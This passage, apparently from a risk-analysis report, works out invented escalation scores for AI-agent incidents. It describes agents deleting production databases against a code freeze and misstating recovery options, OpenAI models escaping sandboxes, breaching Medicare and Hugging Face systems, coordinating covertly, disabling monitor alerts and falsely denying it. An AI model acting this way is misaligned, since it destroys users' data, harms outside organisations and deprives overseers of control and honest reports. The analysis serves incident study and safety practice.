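| Past successes and failures of each safeguard | Bad orders blocked and let through over a year | Estimating the probabilities |

Companies seldom report the figures in the last row, because it doesn't count as an incident when a safeguard works. But nobody can calculate a safeguard's failure rate without knowing how often it succeeded.

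Sidhu and colleagues propose logging guidelines that would supply much of the rest. Companies would record inputs, outputs, model versions and settings, and keep a dated history of changes to an agent's tools and safety measures. The proposed report form also has apparently optional fields for the system's autonomy, its connections to other software and its known safeguards. Reporters can mark several answers as known, estimated or unknown, which would suit a score based partly on guesses.

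The form fits harmful events better than harmless ones. The fields marked with an asterisk, which usually means an answer is required, include who was affected, how, and what type of harm occurred. The list of harm types has no "none" option, and the form has no field for the safeguard that stopped the event.

Fuller logs may also expose customers' data, and removing personal details can make an event harder to reconstruct. The records may be split between companies too. The developer of the invoice agent's model may have a log of its outputs, while the company that uses the agent has the records of the payment system's refusals and knows how carefully the clerk checks the orders.

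## Two deleted databases and a worked score

Companies rarely publish their AI agents' mistakes, but two customers publicly described how coding agents had deleted their live databases. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database, which was restored from a backup. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS, and the backups appeared to be lost too. The cases are only partly comparable, but the second looks like the first with one fewer safeguard.

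### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for business-software executives, was building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the production database, which held the app's live data. According to SaaStr, the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

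The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data with a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved version. He tried one anyway. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked.

Most of the other safeguards were missing or existed only as instructions. Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but Replit had no means of enforcing a freeze. The agent could reach the live data because, unknown to Lemkin, the development and live versions of the app shared one database. Replit also had no mode that let him discuss plans with the agent without letting it change things.

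SaaStr says the agent's false claim about the rollback "nearly prevented data recovery". Replit had documented that a rollback also reverses database changes, as The Stack pointed out, but the agent had no access to the company's internal documentation. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he knew by then. The system that did the damage also misinformed the owner about the remedy, which is a dependent failure with no close parallel in a diesel generator.

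A rough score shows how much this matters. Under the nuclear rule that observed failures stay failed, only the rollback stood between the deletion and a permanent loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rollback fails one time in 20 and that an owner believes the agent and gives up one time in ten. The chance of permanent loss is then

1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 0.145,

almost three times the 0.05 that the rollback's own reliability would suggest.

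TechTarget reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised on 20 July to separate development and production databases automatically. The company also announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the development database. Separating the databases limits what the agent can damage, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to obey a freeze. Lemkin reported that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, and SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce one.

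### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 (the date in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*), the company's coding agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

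The agent ran into a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This required an API token, a key that lets software send commands to the provider, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could delete data. He wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the company had not made the choice obvious. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately and without confirmation.

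PocketOS's regular backups were stored in the same volume as the data and seemed to have vanished too, so Crane restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He does not say which copy Railway used. Reports that PocketOS lost its backups are only partly right, because the data survived, though PocketOS had no usable recent backup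 for about three days.

The OECD's incident monitor covers the case in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary. The entry records a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". It is dated 27 April, the day Crane announced the recovery, so even a rating of realised harm can depend on when someone makes it.

### How far the comparison holds

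| Safeguard | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Failed: the agent broke the freeze despite eleven warnings | Failed: the agent's rules prohibited destructive commands it had no request to run |
| Separate test and live systems | Absent: one database served both | Failed: the agent's token worked on both |
| Permission limit | Absent: the agent had direct access to live data | Failed: the token covered the whole account |
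| Live monitor | Absent | Failed: Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one |
| Enforced human approval | Absent | Absent |
| Delay before deletion takes effect | None reported | Absent from the API, though present on the website |
| Backup | Worked, despite the agent's false claim | Unavailable to the customer for three days, then recovered |

PocketOS had safeguards that Lemkin's app never had. It kept test and live systems apart, and Crane had intended the token for a narrow purpose. Although these safeguards failed, their presence means that removing the rollback from the Replit case would not reproduce the PocketOS case.

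The stakes also differed. If the rollback had failed, Lemkin would have lost the contents of an app he was still building, whereas Crane's customers were running their businesses on the database the agent deleted. The models differed too, since Claude Opus 4.6 did not exist in July 2025. Nobody can tell from two cases how much of the greater harm came from the missing backup and how much from these other differences.

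The two cases show how much can depend on the backup once every earlier safeguard has failed. In both, an agent deleted live data without permission. One owner could restore the data quickly and lost some time, while the other couldn't and spent a weekend rebuilding other companies' bookings. An analyst who scored the Replit case in 2025 would have found that the backup was the last remaining safeguard. The analyst could then have advised other companies to check that an agent cannot delete their backups, but would not have learned about the forgotten token from the score.

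The comparison also depends on which outcome the score is meant to predict. If the outcome is permanent loss of data, both cases were near misses. If it is an outage of more than a day, PocketOS's case was an accident and Lemkin's may have been a near miss.

Backups have failed more completely in other cases. In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal web project. The agent gave it to a software tool as a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that the tool erases and rebuilds. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the reset affected all 22 tables and that backups restored only part of the data.

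An even clearer loss involved files instead of a database. An agent cleaning up a test folder followed links in it to a developer's working files and deleted 48,218 of those files. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent also destroyed the version history that could have restored them, and that the developer had no copy elsewhere. The only evidence is a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

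A single mistake often destroys both the data and the nearest backup. This happened with the developer's files and at PocketOS, where the loss lasted three days. Earlier in 2026, Alexey Grigorev's agent also deleted a course website's database along with its recovery snapshots, Tom's Hardware reported. He got the data back with help from Amazon's cloud support, according to Fortune (2026). A score that treats the backup as independent of the deletion would be too low in all three cases.

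### Two invented anomalies

The two anomalies below and their probabilities are invented. Neither anomaly did any harm. The outcome scored is the permanent loss of live data.

In event A, an agent reads a file outside its task and the monitor misses it. The file might contain a password or token, as one did at PocketOS, and the agent might try to delete live data with it. In event B, an agent with write access deletes some test data and the monitor stops it. The agent might go on to delete live data, which its account also allows.

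The score is the chance of that harmful next step multiplied by the chance that each safeguard fails.

| Factor | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful next step | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Permission limit fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Live monitor fails | 1 | 0.2 |
| Human review fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Backup fails | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| **Score** | **10⁻⁵** | **2 × 10⁻⁵** |

Event B scores twice as high as event A. The permission limit in B has a value of 1 because the agent already has the access it would need. The monitor has a value of 1 in event A because it failed, and keeps its ordinary value of 0.2 in event B even though it worked.

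This treatment of failures suits a diesel generator better than a monitor. A generator that won't start is no use until someone repairs it, but a monitor that misses a file being read may still catch a database being deleted. If the monitor in A kept its ordinary failure probability of 0.2, A would score only 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of B's score. But if the monitor missed the file because someone had switched it off, 1 is the right value. The company can find out which value applies by checking the monitor's settings and testing it on a simulated deletion.

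The chance of a harmful next step is harder to check, because it depends on why the agent acted. Crane published an explanation in which the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. But the agent wrote this after the deletion, and it may not describe what led to the command. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep an agent's activity logs, including any reasoning it wrote before the action, and make them available to investigators.

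### What the three changes do to the ranking

| Assumption | Event A | Event B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | B |
| Broader permissions | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | A |
| No backups | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | B |
| More capable model | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | B |

With broader permissions, the chance that the permission limit fails becomes 1. A's score rises tenfold, but B's doesn't change because its agent already had the access, so their order reverses. The PocketOS case resembles event A after this change. The agent found a token that gave access to the whole account, and finding it was the main step towards the deletion. Finding it would have been nearly harmless if the token could only manage domains.

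Removing the backups multiplies A's score by 20 and B's by 50, because A's backup fails one time in 20 and B's fails one time in 50. In general, removing a safeguard that fails with probability q multiplies the score by 1/q, so an event's score rises most when its most reliable safeguard is removed.

Suppose the more capable model is three times as likely to take the harmful next step, because it attempts more on its own, and human review fails three times as often, because the model's work is harder to follow. Both scores rise ninefold, and B still ranks first. Applying the same capability factor to every anomaly doesn't change which one an analyst should investigate first.

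Greater capability changes the ranking of events only if it affects them unequally, which it may well do. If the stronger model is also three times as likely to get past the permission limit, A rises to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ and overtakes B, whose agent had no limit to get past. A stronger model may also be better at telling test data from live data. If this keeps B's chance of a harmful next step at 0.05 while A's triples, B scores 6 × 10⁻⁵ and also falls below A. An analyst ranking anomalies for a future model therefore has to ask what a stronger model would do differently in each one.

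### When one safeguard weakens another

If the reviewer relies on the monitor's alerts, the review's chance of failing once the monitor has failed may be much higher than the 0.1 used so far. Suppose it is 0.5.

A becomes 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

B becomes 0.05 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10⁻⁴.

Both scores rise fivefold, so their order stays the same. B's score rises even though its monitor worked on the day, because in both events live data can disappear only if the monitor misses the deletion, which leaves the reviewer without an alert. A company that ignored the link would underestimate the risk of each event by a factor of five.

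The reviewer's overall record can hide this weakness. In event B the monitor misses one harmful action in five. If the reviewer misses half of those and catches every action the monitor flags, the reviewer's overall miss rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. An analyst who saw that 10% rate in an audit might reasonably enter 0.1 in the calculation. The audit therefore has to count cases without a monitor alert separately.

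A link between the deletion and the backup's failure can raise one event's score much more than the other's. Suppose that B's agent can also delete backups, and that half of its harmful deletions would destroy them. The backup's chance of failure rises from 0.02 to 0.5, and B's score rises 25-fold to 5 × 10⁻⁴. If A's backup is out of the agent's reach, B's score is now 50 times A's instead of twice A's. The company can check whether an agent could delete the backups by listing everything its account has permission to delete. As PocketOS found, the list also has to include whatever the agent could delete with any credentials it could find.

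### How errors affect the order

A threefold error in a single input can reverse the ranking of A and B. If the chance of a harmful next step in A is 0.06 instead of 0.02, A scores 3 × 10⁻⁵ and overtakes B. A also overtakes B if the monitor in B fails one time in 15 instead of one in five, which reduces B's score to about 7 × 10⁻⁶.

Errors in several inputs make the order even less certain. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth and is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The review's error cancels out because both events use the same review, and the two values of 1 are fixed. That leaves six uncertain inputs. The standard deviation of each one's logarithm is ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.67, and for the ratio of the two scores it is 0.67 × √6 = 1.64. B's lead of ln 2 = 0.69 is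 less than half of that, so A has about a one-in-three chance of being the riskier event.

This evidence is too thin to justify investigating B before A. A company should put both in the same band and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is quicker to investigate.

Large differences are much safer to act on. The Replit deletion scored 0.145, also based on invented numbers, which is 14,500 times event A's score. If all four of A's uncertain inputs were three times too low, its score would rise 81-fold, to about 8 × 10⁻⁴, and the Replit score would still be far higher. This is unsurprising, because the Replit agent had already deleted live data while A's agent had only read a file. But a company with hundreds of anomalies could use even rough scores to pick out the few that got past most of their safeguards.

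### Combining the three results

The three changes leave each event with three new scores, and a company may want a single number for its list.

One option is to take the worst case, which is 2 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻³ for B. This is simple and requires no judgement about which change is likely. But both figures come from the loss of the backups, so the other changes don't affect the ranking. Making the backups more reliable doesn't lower the worst-case score either, because that score assumes they are lost. If the company made B's backup ten times more reliable, B's original score would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but its worst case would stay at 10⁻³.

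A weighted average includes all three changes. With equal weights, A scores 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ and B scores 4 × 10⁻⁴. Equal weights are hard to defend if the company is about to give its agents broader permissions and has no plans to abandon its backups. Weights of 0.9 for broader permissions, 0.09 for a more capable model and 0.01 for no backups give about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ for A and 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ for B. Changing the weights reversed the order without any new information about either event, so anyone who publishes such an average should also publish the weights.

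Both methods also treat the changes as alternatives, but the changes can happen together. PocketOS had an overly broad token, no usable recent backup and a newer model than Replit's agent could have used. Combining the three changes multiplies A's score by 10 × 20 × 9 = 1,800, to 0.018, and B's by 1 × 50 × 9 = 450, to 0.009. A then ranks above B, although B ranked higher under two of the three changes taken separately, and also in both the worst case and the equally weighted average.

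Reporting all three results avoids these problems, though it makes the list longer. If the company also reports the original score, readers can calculate how much each change multiplies it and then estimate the effect of a combination, as long as the changes act on different factors. If one event scores higher than the others under every change, the company can investigate it first without having to agree on weights. Neither A nor B scores higher under every change. If the company can investigate only one of them this week, it should use the result for the change it plans to make next, choosing A if it is about to expand permissions and B if it is about to move to a new backup provider.

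## OpenAI's agents in 2026: would the early anomalies have ranked high?

An escalation score is useful only if it picks out dangerous anomalies before something worse happens. OpenAI's record for 2026 allows a rough test, because the company has published accounts of several nearly harmless events and a serious one. The serious one happened in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of hacking skill. An analyst can work out how the earlier events would have scored at the time.

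### What happened and who knew

In one early event, an internal OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been told to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed computing environment, should have blocked outside access. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took an hour to find a way out. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six successive records cited it.

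OpenAI published this account on 20 July without dating the event. It had paused the model, changed the safeguards and restored limited access "several weeks" earlier, so the event probably happened in June at the latest.

On 18 June another agent, assigned to research medical spending, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had refused it some information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

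| Date | Event | Who knew, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training left each other notes on a shared internal service and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed some of this around 26 May |
| By about June | A model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub | OpenAI closed the post quickly and described the event on 20 July |
| 18 June | An agent got into the Medicare portal | OpenAI had documented it by 12 August and told Australia on 10 September |
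| 26 June–4 July | Agents in a hacking test took control of the shared service | An alert went off on 27 June, and staff found the takeover on 5 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
| 20 September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | OpenAI stopped the run and had disclosed the event by 25 September |
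| 3 and 6 October | Two models interfered with an internal monitor | OpenAI disclosed it on 20 October |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the source for most of the dates from May to July, describes two occasions when staff could have stopped the hacking tests before the breach. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the tests and saw that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and on 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter limits and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day.

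OpenAI later allowed three outside researchers to examine the breach. Two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board and found that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's code, but the change never reached a release.

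### Scoring the GitHub post

Scoring the GitHub event requires an outcome, and a reasonable one is that an agent damages another organisation's system or takes private data from it. The probabilities below are invented, but they are based only on what OpenAI's staff could have known when they found the post: the sandbox had failed, the agent was trying only to publish a result, and staff had reacted quickly but too late to keep the method private.

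| Factor | As it happened | Broader permissions | One fewer safeguard | More capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox fails | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent acts against an outside system | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| That system's defences fail | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's staff don't stop it in time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Score** | **5 × 10⁻⁴** | **5 × 10⁻³** | **10⁻³** | **7.5 × 10⁻³** |

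The failed sandbox accounts for much of the score. If an older model had tried the same thing and given up, in a sandbox that fails one time in 100, the event would have scored 5 × 10⁻⁶.

Here, broader permissions mean the agent has a working password for someone else's system. Direct internet access would not have changed the score, because the agent had already reached the internet. The missing safeguard is the staff's reaction, and removing it only doubles the score because that reaction was already unreliable.

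Assuming a more capable model produces the highest score, and it is also the change OpenAI had some evidence for at the time. Earlier models had stopped at the sandbox and this one had not, so an even more persistent model could plausibly do something worse. This evidence supports a higher score for a more capable model, but it doesn't support the specific factor of 15.

None of the three changes covers a different task, and that omission turned out to matter a great deal. An agent in a hacking test has a goal that involves breaking into something, and OpenAI ran those tests with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. If the chance of acting against an outside system is 0.3 in such a test, the score becomes 0.015, thirty times the original. NASA's step of generalizing from a shuttle anomaly was meant to catch such cases. After a model had broken out of one sandbox,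 it would have been natural in June to list the other sandboxes that held similar models, though it is easier to pick out the hacking test now that the outcome is known.

A score for a single run also leaves out how many runs there are. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, according to Wijk and colleagues. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of harming an outsider, the chance that at least one would do so was

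1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

This assumes the agents act independently, but these agents shared what they found, so one agent's success raised the chances of all the others on the message board.

### Was the pause the right size?

After the GitHub post and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, because steps that are acceptable individually can have an unacceptable combined result. In one incident, a model got past a scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem.

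Deleting the post and repairing the hole in the sandbox would have been a weaker response, and hard to defend even in June, because the alarming fact was that the model had spent an hour looking for a hole. OpenAI fixed the shared service on 5 and 6 July, and agents found another way through it within about two days, which was direct evidence against relying on repairs.

The pause and the monitor look proportionate for the model's internal use. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten harmful sessions would reduce the score from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and pausing a model with few users probably did the company little harm. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the decision to take the model offline and said none of the failures was really unexpected.

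The case for a stronger response depends on where else the problem could occur. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs such as the hacking tests. The company estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how effective the safeguards were.

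The takeover of the shared service justified a strong response more than the GitHub post did. The actual harm was an outage, but the agents had already attacked one of the company's own systems. With the same 0.3 chance that they attack an outside system, the takeover scores 0.015 if the analyst treats the network boundary as failed. If the analyst gives the repairs a 90% chance of holding, it scores 0.0015, which is still three times the GitHub post's score. The takeover ranks higher as long as the true chance of an outside attack is above 0.1.

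OpenAI therefore responded to what was probably the less dangerous event with a pause and new monitoring, and to the more dangerous one with repairs and a restart two days later. This may be because different people handled them. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realize how important the message board was. Another team had seen agents using one in May, but that information had not reached the leaders, much like the engineer's memo after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, which did not reach the people who needed it.

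By September, OpenAI was responding very differently. An agent queried an outside chatbot, which did about as little harm as posting to GitHub, but the company then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents involving US government websites, so the September event may not fully explain it. If it does, the change makes sense, because after July OpenAI had good reason to raise its estimate of what an agent might do once it was outside.

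### What OpenAI calls low severity

Before restoring access to the model that had posted to GitHub, OpenAI replayed a small set of past situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be "low-severity". It gave three examples of low-severity misbehaviour but did not define the term.

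In the first, the model started a second coding agent with the usual checks turned off, although it could have done the job with them on. In the second, it found that a computer it had been using was gone and began exploring others. It got into machines assigned to the same user and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In the third, it ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out.

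The "low-severity" label fits the harm that occurred in all three cases, but an escalation score would rate them differently. An access limit stopped the model from entering other employees' machines, so broader permissions would have made that event worse. The shutdown command failed because the machine was already stuck, not because a safeguard stopped it. The European aviation scheme would treat that escape as luck and give it a low weight. Still, the command could affect only one machine, so "low-severity" may be right even for its worst outcome.

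In its August report, OpenAI announced plans for a more formal system of severity levels, each with a required response. The levels would cover behaviour such as trying to get round a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorisation, and defeating another organisation's security controls. The most severe alerts already reach staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

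These triggers depend on what the agent did, not on an estimate of what might follow. The GitHub post would qualify as getting round a boundary, and the May notes as unauthorised coordination. Applying the triggers is quicker than scoring each anomaly and leaves less room for optimistic estimates. But a company whose agents try to get round boundaries every day will still need some way to rank the attempts, and OpenAI's plan mentions levels without explaining how staff should choose between them.

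OpenAI published six more incidents in September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

The October incidents tested the new arrangements. In one, a model took an instruction not to send messages as a reason to block the monitor's alerts. In the other, a model removed the monitoring from some software and later told the user that it had not. TRT Haber's *OpenAI’ın yapay zekaları kendi güvenlik denetimini devre dışı bıraktı* reports that OpenAI placed neither incident in its highest-priority class and neither model was automatically stopped. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside party as affected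 and had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

An escalation score might well have ranked these two anomalies higher. A missing monitor does no damage by itself, but like a failed diesel generator, it adds risk until somebody restores it. How much risk it adds depends on what the agent does in the meantime.

### Choosing anomalies by their sequels

The GitHub post looks important partly because of what OpenAI's agents did afterwards. If there had been no breach in July, few people outside the company would remember the post. A fair test would start with all the anomalies that looked equally alarming in June and count how many led to something serious.

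Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such events there were, and OpenAI may not know either. We can't infer the total from the GitHub post and the breach, because they would look the same whether there were 50 events or 5,000. If there were 50 and one was followed by a serious incident, the rate is 2%, and pausing a model after each event might be reasonable. If there were 5,000, the rate is 0.02%, and a company that paused for a day each time would hardly ever run its models.

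The figures OpenAI has released don't show whether the early anomalies would have ranked high. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and is reviewing around 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and should take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. But the count of organisations covers only outsiders the agents affected, so it leaves out sandbox escapes that affected no outsiders. OpenAI has also said its review covers billions of runs, but that total includes all runs, most of them presumably uneventful.

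The July tests come closest to having a denominator. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them used the message board, and roughly 58% of those took part in the attack. But these percentages describe one connected event, so counting the attack as 700 independent failures would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

A better test would use raters who don't know what happened after each incident. An organiser could give them descriptions of the GitHub post, the takeover of the shared service, the six incidents from September and a random sample of other anomalies from OpenAI's logs, leaving out all later events. The method would pass if the raters scored the takeover and the GitHub post near the top. It would be hard to find AI specialists who hadn't read about the breach, but engineers from aviation or nuclear power might be suitable. The random sample is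 essential because OpenAI chose which incidents to publish.

### Scores that arrive too late

Scoring also cannot help when nobody notices the event. The Medicare event went unnoticed in June and July, so it could not influence any decision in those months. On 18 June it was arguably the most serious event of the year so far. By the outcome used for the GitHub post, it barely needed a score, because an agent had already taken non-public data from another organisation.

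OpenAI documented the access by 12 August, 55 days after it happened and a month after the breach of Hugging Face. The Australian government's own systems had not detected it either. OpenAI then waited until 10 September to email a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September Australian time and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

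At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Australia set up a task force and is considering compulsory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI told the hearing it would welcome. Documents the government released on 23 November show that news of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

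OpenAI learned of even the Hugging Face breach indirectly. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Two days later, an alert flagged agents interfering with OpenAI's systems, and staff investigating it found the stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection, its post about the GitHub event said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access. That statement may be true, since it concerned a limited internal deployment and the breach happened in tests. But a reader who used the post to judge the risk from OpenAI's agents would have greatly underestimated it.

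Detection has since improved. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Cutting the delay from weeks to days may improve scoring more than any refinement of the probabilities.

### Precursors, or separate faults?

People who see the early events as precursors can cite OpenAI's concession that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

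In both May and July, agents used the same kind of shared service, often because they had a task they couldn't complete. The agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May couldn't complete its task without it. In the hacking tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. After the first event, a safety team could have looked for impossible tasks and removed them.

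Training may have linked the events even more closely. The agents that set up the message board in July had been trained during the weeks when the earlier one was open. In one of the training runs behind the main model, serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply as training went on. OpenAI also found cases in which models had earned rewards for getting round limits, which makes such behaviour more likely next time. Event trees don't account for this kind of learning, which doesn't happen in equipment such as diesel generators. If an AI model is still in training, an uncorrected anomaly may raise the probabilities on every later tree.

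OpenAI describes the breach as an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents coincided. It has found no evidence that the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May, in an unrelated project, was connected to the intrusion in July. The agents also used a different weakness in July than in June. The GitHub model was following a contest's instructions, and the Medicare agent was looking for statistics. On this view, a writer who knows about the breach can pick four or five unrelated faults out of billions of runs and make them look like a sequence.

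One commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. Outside evidence can't settle this yet, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

The two readings fit different events. The May notes and the takeover of the shared service were precursors in the strict sense, since each contained part of the sequence that ended at Hugging Face. The evidence that the GitHub post and the Medicare access were precursors is weaker. In both, as in the breach, an agent met a barrier and looked for a way round it, but it is unclear whether the same model was involved. That shared tendency justified checking the other sandboxes in June, but it would not have been grounds for expecting a breach of Hugging Face in July.

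## Estimating the probabilities for AI: re-run tests and expert risk models

The scores for the invoice agent and for OpenAI's early anomalies use invented probabilities. A company can get better ones from a re-run test, in which it repeats an event many times with one thing changed, such as the AI model or a safeguard, and counts the outcomes. Where that is impossible, experts can build a risk model and estimate the probabilities themselves.

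The invoice agent's score of 0.074 is based on a guess that a stronger model would find and use a manager's password after 30% of refusals. A re-run test could replace that guess with a measurement. Suppose the company runs the stronger model through the same night 20 times, in a copy of its systems where no money can move, and the model finds and uses the password six times. The observed rate is 30%, but six out of 20 would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 15% and 52%. This range is called a 95% confidence interval because the method used to calculate it captures the true value about 95 times in 100. It puts the score between 0.046 and 0.113. With 60 out of 200 runs, the interval would narrow to 24–37% and the score to between 0.063 and 0.086.

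Low probabilities are much harder to measure. If a harmful outcome never occurs in n runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a harmful outcome, and showing that it is below 10⁻⁶, the nuclear programme's basic threshold, takes about three million. Long runs make this expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars.

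An event tree reduces the number of test runs needed, because a company can measure the probabilities of several fairly common failures separately and multiply them to estimate the probability of a rare one. But the company has to test each safeguard under the conditions that the earlier failures create.

### Ten runs out of 122

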